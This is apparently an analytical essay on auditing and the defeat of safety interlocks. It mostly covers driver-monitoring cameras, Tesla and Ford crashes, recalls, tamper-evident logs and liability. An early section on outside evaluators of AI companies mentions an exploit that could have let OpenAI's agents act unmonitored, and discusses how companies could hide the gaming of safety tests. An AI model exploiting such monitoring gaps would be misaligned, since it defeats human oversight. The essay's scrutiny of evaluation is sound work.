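The two METR arrangements can be set beside the two kinds of audit in Gujarat:

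| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| What the tester sees | The plant, on an agreed day | The same | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Records and models from one training run |
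| Who can interfere with the report | The plant, which could withhold payment | Nobody | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential matter |
| Who rechecks the tester | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, one reading in five | Nobody with the same access | Nobody with the same access |

The case for giving evaluators inside access is that they find things outsiders couldn't. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, one researcher each from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

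METR has also published criticism of companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one. METR can be blunt because it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August.

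A company that chooses its evaluators can influence them even if it pays them nothing, because it can decline to invite them back. The Hugging Face investigation provides direct evidence. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Although they had no fee to lose, they felt a milder form of the pressure that led Gujarat's auditors to shade their reports to keep clients.

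OpenAI's terms also fall well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

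The rule about conversations does the most to hinder detection of deliberate gaming. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company ran a safety test five times and reported the best result. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are incomplete, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against rumours and misunderstandings, but in a case like Volkswagen's, where insiders knew what the software did, such a remark could be an auditor's best lead.

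How much redaction matters depends on whether readers can tell what is missing. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, METR stated that, except where its report said so, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the summer pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, the public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Even narrow redactions can remove central evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so readers know that they can't check METR's conclusion.

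Anthropic compares its arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He objects that banks get whole teams with decades of established process, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. More basically, a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

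METR's terms at Anthropic seem clearly better than black-box testing alone, and OpenAI's seem useful for the questions that each assessor has agreed to answer. Both companies still choose their testers, and nobody rechecks the evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could grant and revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund, which resembles Gujarat's central pool. But the Frontier Model Forum, which would get the fund started, is the companies' own industry body. If the companies also went on choosing their evaluators, the fund would copy Gujarat's payment rule but not its lottery or back-checks.

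### When cheating pays

A maker that cares only about money will cheat if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a carmaker saves €300 per car by fitting a cheap cabin camera and hiding its weakness during testing. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed 300 ÷ 0.05 = €6,000 per car to make cheating unprofitable.

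| Chance of detection | Penalty per car that cancels a gain of €300 |
|---|---|
| 1% | €30,000 |
| 5% | €6,000 |
| 10% | €3,000 |
| 20% | €1,500 |

The terms on which a verifier works affect the chance that a cheat is detected and published. Suppose a verifier tests one model in four, notices the cheat in 40% of the models it tests, and gets half of its findings published. The chance is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%. If the maker can no longer block publication, the chance doubles and the penalty needed to deter cheating halves to €3,000. White-box access that raised the 40% to 80% would have the same effect, and both changes together would reduce the penalty to €1,500.

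For a model that sells 500,000 cars, the gain from gaming is €150 million, and a penalty of €6,000 per car comes to €3 billion. Courts may hesitate to impose a penalty that large, and a smaller maker couldn't pay it. The EU's maximum of €30,000 per vehicle would be enough to deter gaming at any chance of detection above 1%, but only if the Commission were prepared to impose it.

If the maker also has to hand back what it gained, the penalty needed on top falls slightly, from €6,000 to €5,700, because the maker then keeps the €300 only in the 95% of cases where nobody finds out. A delayed penalty has to be larger. Volkswagen sold its diesels for more than six years before it admitted the cheating, and at an interest rate of 5%, a penalty six years away has to be about €8,000 to deter as much as €6,000 today.

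The calculation also treats the company as one person who makes the decision and bears the cost. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may have changed jobs by the time anyone finds the cheat, and a fine on the company won't affect him. A verifier who might find it next month would deter him more than a much larger fine six years away.

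## Checking interlocks after sale, and who answers for defeat

Someone has to keep checking a product after sale to find new cheats. Approval before sale covers one version of the product and the tricks testers had thought of at the time. Drivers trying to defeat monitoring have since moved from steering-wheel weights to doll heads, and a carmaker can, within weeks, replace the monitoring software in most of the cars it has sold.

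An update can tighten or loosen an interlock. Tesla made its camera checks stricter during 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (2026). But SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted version 14.3.3 of the self-driving software as giving drivers fewer warnings. Drivers can't tell whether fewer warnings come from a better classifier or from a looser threshold that lets more inattentive driving through.

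### Version records and logs

The simplest tool is a record that ties every test result to a software version. UN Regulation 156 already requires carmakers to track the software in their cars and to assess whether an update affects a car's approval. For an interlock, the record should also list every change to a threshold or warning time, with the results of rerunning the old tests on the new version. Without such a record, a rating can stay on a website long after the software it describes is no longer in use, as happened with IIHS's ratings of Tesla.

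A log of what the product did in use is good evidence only if nobody can edit it afterwards. Engineers can ensure this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. The car computes a code for each log entry from the entry and the previous code:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone deletes a warning from the log, every later code changes. The maker could recompute them all, so the car also sends the latest code to the regulator once a week. That code reveals nothing about the driver, but the regulator can check later whether the log still produces it. The method only protects entries after the car has written them, so if a doll's head fools the car into recording an attentive driver, the log will still pass the check.

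Many cars record too little for tampering to be the main worry. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

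In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and the data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before it. In Philadelphia, the module kept data from only the last two seconds before impact. Investigators could establish that BlueCruise was on only with help from Ford, which needed a special tool from the camera's supplier.

The NTSB notes that since 2022 the EU has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. US regulators planned to consider a similar rule but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now wants every new car with partial automation to record when the system was on, when it was blocked from starting, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. These records would settle most disputes about inattention. They would help less with spoofing, because a good fake triggers no alerts, so the log would also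 need measurements such as how much the driver's head moved.

### Looking for cheats in fleet data

A maker that receives data from its cars can search for patterns that no living driver produces, such as a gaze that doesn't leave the road for 30 minutes. But because cheating is rare, most of the flagged trips can be honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trip in 1,000 involves a fake face, and that a check flags 95% of those trips and 0.5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 trips, it flags 95 with a fake face and about 500 honest ones, so about five out of six flagged trips are honest.

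Acting only on repeated flags protects most honest drivers. If the maker steps in after three flagged trips out of ten, a driver with a 0.5% chance of a false flag per trip has about one chance in 70,000 of reaching that threshold. But false flags cluster on particular people. A driver with a drooping eyelid, whom the check flags on 30% of trips, would reach it 62% of the time. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, such as a request to turn the head, before a penalty.

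Crash reports are also fleet data, but they are a poor way to compare companies. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford 35. The NTSB found that 83% of Tesla's reports came from data sent by the car, whereas Ford's system wasn't built to detect such crashes. Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes from a post on a message board and of the other from the NTSB. Ranking makers by number of reports would penalise those that detect more of their crashes.

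Even Tesla's crash data has gaps. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the company mostly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Tesla also chooses what to publish. A letter released by Senator Markey's office (June 2026), citing a Reuters investigation, accused Tesla of promoting its self-driving software with misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

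### Secret shoppers and suspensions

A verifier that doesn't want to rely on the maker's data can act as a customer. It buys a car from a dealer and spoofing gadgets from the online shops that drivers use, then tries the gadgets on the car after every software update. Testing four gadgets three times each, at five minutes an attempt, takes an hour. That is too few attempts to establish a low success rate, but enough to notice that an update has brought back a vulnerability that had been fixed. The verifier has to stay anonymous, which is hard because the maker can see where a connected car is kept.

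When a maker catches a user cheating, it can withdraw the function. Tesla's penalties range from a lockout for the rest of the drive to the permanent ban that Gatollari describes. Electrek reports that drivers who collect too many "strikes" for inattention lose the self-driving software for a week.

The maker has a commercial reason to enforce its terms leniently, because it loses a paying customer with every permanent ban. To judge whether Tesla enforces its terms, outsiders need to know how many drivers it has banned, for what, and how many successfully appealed. A regulator could require those figures every quarter, as it already does for recalls.

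### The recall of two million Teslas

If a design fault lets many people misuse a product, suspending them one at a time is the wrong remedy. A recall requires the maker to fix every unit, though the Tesla case shows that much work remains after the fix is released.

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. Two years later, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, which was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19.

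The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks, so the interlock had worked as designed, but they still weren't watching the road. The analysis doesn't show that Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers, and NHTSA did not base its case on crash rates. NHTSA also compared Tesla with other makers and called the company an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver checks with a system that would run almost anywhere.

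Tesla disagreed with the analysis but filed a recall on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. It conceded in the filing that in some circumstances the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended its use after repeated inattention.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy worked. The agency's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons. NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Tesla had said that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released related updates outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

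The 20 crashes after the recall came to fewer than five a month, down from 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. The drop is hard to interpret because the update reached cars gradually, reports arrive late, and nobody published the miles driven in the two periods. NHTSA's own test is more direct. In a letter to Tesla, the agency wrote that with the camera covered, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This was only one condition in a preliminary test, but it is the one a driver trying to cheat the system would choose.

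By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and doesn't show whether the update works. The query into its effect appears to still be open, more than two and a half years after it began.

NHTSA has since asked the same question of Waymo. CBT News reports that in November 2026 the agency opened a query into 2,895 of the company's driverless cars over violations involving school buses, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had completed its software fix.

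### Forty-three videos

On 9 September 2026, the Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from his office, lists five questions he wanted answered by 30 September. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the cabin camera against obstructions, sunglasses and hats, and what findings would lead it to call the monitoring defective.

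He also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly added in a software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). The message would encourage drowsy drivers to use a system that needs constant supervision when they are less able to supervise it.

A genuine clip of a car driving on with a sleeping person behind the wheel shows that the interlock can fail on the road. But forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, since people post what gets attention and could stage some of the videos. They also don't show whether a driver fooled the camera or the camera missed closed eyes, and those problems need different fixes. The regulator's two current investigations of Full Self-Driving concern other faults. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes one into warnings in poor visibility, covering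 3.2 million cars, and another into traffic violations, covering 2.9 million.

Viviani (2026) reports in *Dashcam* that a Tesla hit a California Highway Patrol car in October, injuring two people, and that the driver claimed he had been asleep while the car drove itself. Confirming a claim like that takes the kind of log the NTSB is asking for.

### How two Ford drivers passed as attentive

Neither of the NTSB's crashes involved a gadget. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the navigation screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's camera gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

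Euro NCAP's test for repeated glances instead adds up the time a driver spends looking away from the road, and requires detection when the total reaches 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the clock. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system built to that rule would probably have warned him once more. He might not have heeded it, since he had already received two alerts in that half-minute and gone back to the screen.

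The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and speeding through a work zone. The camera classed her as looking at the windshield for the final five seconds, but the one picture it saved showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in the same model and look at a phone held there. The system consistently classed his gaze as on the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways, because the camera sits on the steering column and can't see what is between the wheel and the windshield.

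The NTSB recommended that Ford make its driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held between the driver and the road. It also asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with partial automation. NHTSA has researched such standards for years but has not set one.

### What a car may remember about its driver

The Philadelphia picture would be difficult to keep under Europe's rules for distraction warnings. Tuccille's *Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers* quotes the regulation, which says these systems may not continuously record, or retain "any data other than what is necessary" for their purpose. An explanatory memorandum adds that they may not identify the driver. The system only needs to know where the driver is looking now to give a warning, so it has no need to keep old images. Investigators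 would therefore find no picture of a doll's head after a crash, and engineers could not review old footage to see when a new defeat device first appeared.

The case for the limit is strong. The camera points at the driver's face throughout every trip, and drivers have reason to doubt that the data will stay in the car. Tuccille cites a 2024 New York Times report on drivers whose insurance premiums rose because their cars had passed on their driving habits. Distrust also leads people to defeat the interlock. Sellers already offer 3D-printed covers for driver-facing cameras, and someone who covers the lens for privacy also disables the safety check. People have less reason to do this if the camera can be shown not to keep its data.

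But without the saved picture, the Philadelphia record would have shown a driver looking ahead for five seconds, and investigators would have had much less reason to test the phone. A strict limit on retention also protects the maker, because nobody can then prove from the car's own records that its camera accepted a photograph.

Much of the conflict goes away if the car does the checking itself. It can compare the last half hour of head movements, prompt the driver to respond if they look artificial, and delete the data at the end of the trip. It could save a picture only if it detects a crash. This approach can't reveal tricks that engineers haven't imagined, because the car keeps only the measurements they thought to include. Volunteers who agree to longer recording could fill some of that gap, though people who cheat are unlikely to volunteer.

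The scope of the European limit is also unclear. It covers the warning system, and a carmaker could argue that deciding whether the steering assistance may continue is a separate purpose that needs separate data. The same question would arise for the identity check that Tesla appears to be preparing.

### The case against the driver

California's 2025 ban, SB 1313, puts the blame for spoofing on anyone who uses, buys, possesses, makes, sells or advertises a device "specifically designed" to interfere with driver monitoring. A separate clause bans equipping a car with any device that someone is using for that purpose. The Legislature needed both because a seller can call a plastic celebrity head a dashboard ornament. The second clause covers the driver who hangs it in front of the camera.

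The argument for this approach is that a driver who hangs a photograph of himself in front of the camera does so deliberately, knows what the check is for, and endangers people who never agreed to the risk. If the maker had to pay for his crash, honest buyers would face higher prices and stricter cameras that give them more false alarms. Tesla supported the bill, and nobody registered opposition. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1313* (2024) quotes Tesla's complaint that defeat devices force carmakers to spend resources on countering them.

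SB 1313 does not cover ways of fooling driver monitoring that need no device. According to the committee's own analysis, AAA's researchers had fooled every kind of monitoring without tools. A driver who evades monitoring by learning the timing of the warnings does not violate the law.

Enforcement looks thin. A violation is an infraction, with a base fine of up to $100 for the first and $250 for the third, before surcharges. Press accounts of drivers caught asleep mention other offences. The Highway Patrol fined one man for unsafe speed after filming him apparently unconscious at about 60 mph, according to Estado de Minas' *Tesla* (2026). The Russian news article *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026) reports that NBC counted 13 California drivers fined for such behaviour, but it does not name the charge. Police in Ontario charged a sleeping driver in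 November 2026, and the penalty was 490 Canadian dollars.

An officer who sees a car at speed can notice a driver's closed eyes but is unlikely to spot a photograph near the mirror. Video may not help either. Guessing Headlights' *An Uber Passenger Filmed His Driver Apparently Asleep at the Wheel* reports that the passenger took his clip of the driver, who was in a Tesla, to the Orange County sheriff. By the passenger's account, deputies declined it because they would have had to see the offence themselves. The ban is probably most effective against American shops, less so against drivers, and least against sellers in China.

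### The case against the maker

The opposing view is that a maker must answer for any defeat of an interlock that it could have foreseen. A maker can fix a weakness in two million cars with one update, while the police would have to catch drivers one at a time. It also hears about new tricks early, because sellers advertise them. NHTSA reasoned this way in the Tesla case. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part, and it treated that as evidence of a defect in the car, regardless of the drivers' own fault.

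The argument is stronger when the maker's advertising invites the misuse. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department found Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Electrek describes an official Tesla video, captioned "Try it yourself", of a driver making espresso with his hands off the wheel. Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at the NTSB's meeting on the BlueCruise crashes showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

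Makers can't foresee every trick, so a workable rule would give them a reasonable time to ship a fix after a trick becomes public. A carmaker would not be at fault a month after first encountering a new gadget. But printed photographs have apparently fooled some Teslas since 2022, and four years is long enough for a company that updates its cars several times a year.

Both views can be right about the same crash, because authorities can fine the driver and also order the maker to repair its camera. The NTSB blamed the two Ford drivers first. The contributing causes it listed include the Ford system's failure to detect a stationary car and the lack of a limit on speed, but not the driver monitoring. The NTSB still told Ford to change the monitoring, because other distracted drivers will have the same camera.

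### When the employer gives the order

A business that tells its workers to bypass an interlock doesn't fit either view well. The worker who hangs up the photograph is the user, but may lose the job by refusing. The maker can't be expected to stop an organisation that has service tools, spare time and authority over the people the interlock protects. SB 1313 has no clause about employers. A firm that buys defeat devices for its drivers probably breaks the law as a buyer, but one that only lets them know it expects no lockouts may not.

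The fines wouldn't deter it anyway. Suppose a delivery company has 200 vans, and each driver answers messages for ten minutes a shift while the van steers itself. Over 250 shifts a year, that is about 8,300 hours, worth $250,000 at $30 an hour. If police caught one van in ten each year and every base fine were $250, the base fines would total $5,000.

Most of the responsibility should fall on the business, which gains from the bypass and could end it with one instruction. Enforcing this requires workplace law, with inspectors and penalties that grow with the size of the firm, more than traffic fines. The maker shares the blame if it supplied the means, such as a fleet setting that silences the alerts, or if it did nothing when its data showed the same bypass in all 200 vans.

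Orders to switch off safety alerts are hard to prove because managers seldom put them in writing. If the system logged which account changed each setting, and the employer couldn't edit the log, it would show whether the driver or the office had switched off the alerts. The log wouldn't record a spoken order, so workers also need a way to report one without going through the manager who gave it.
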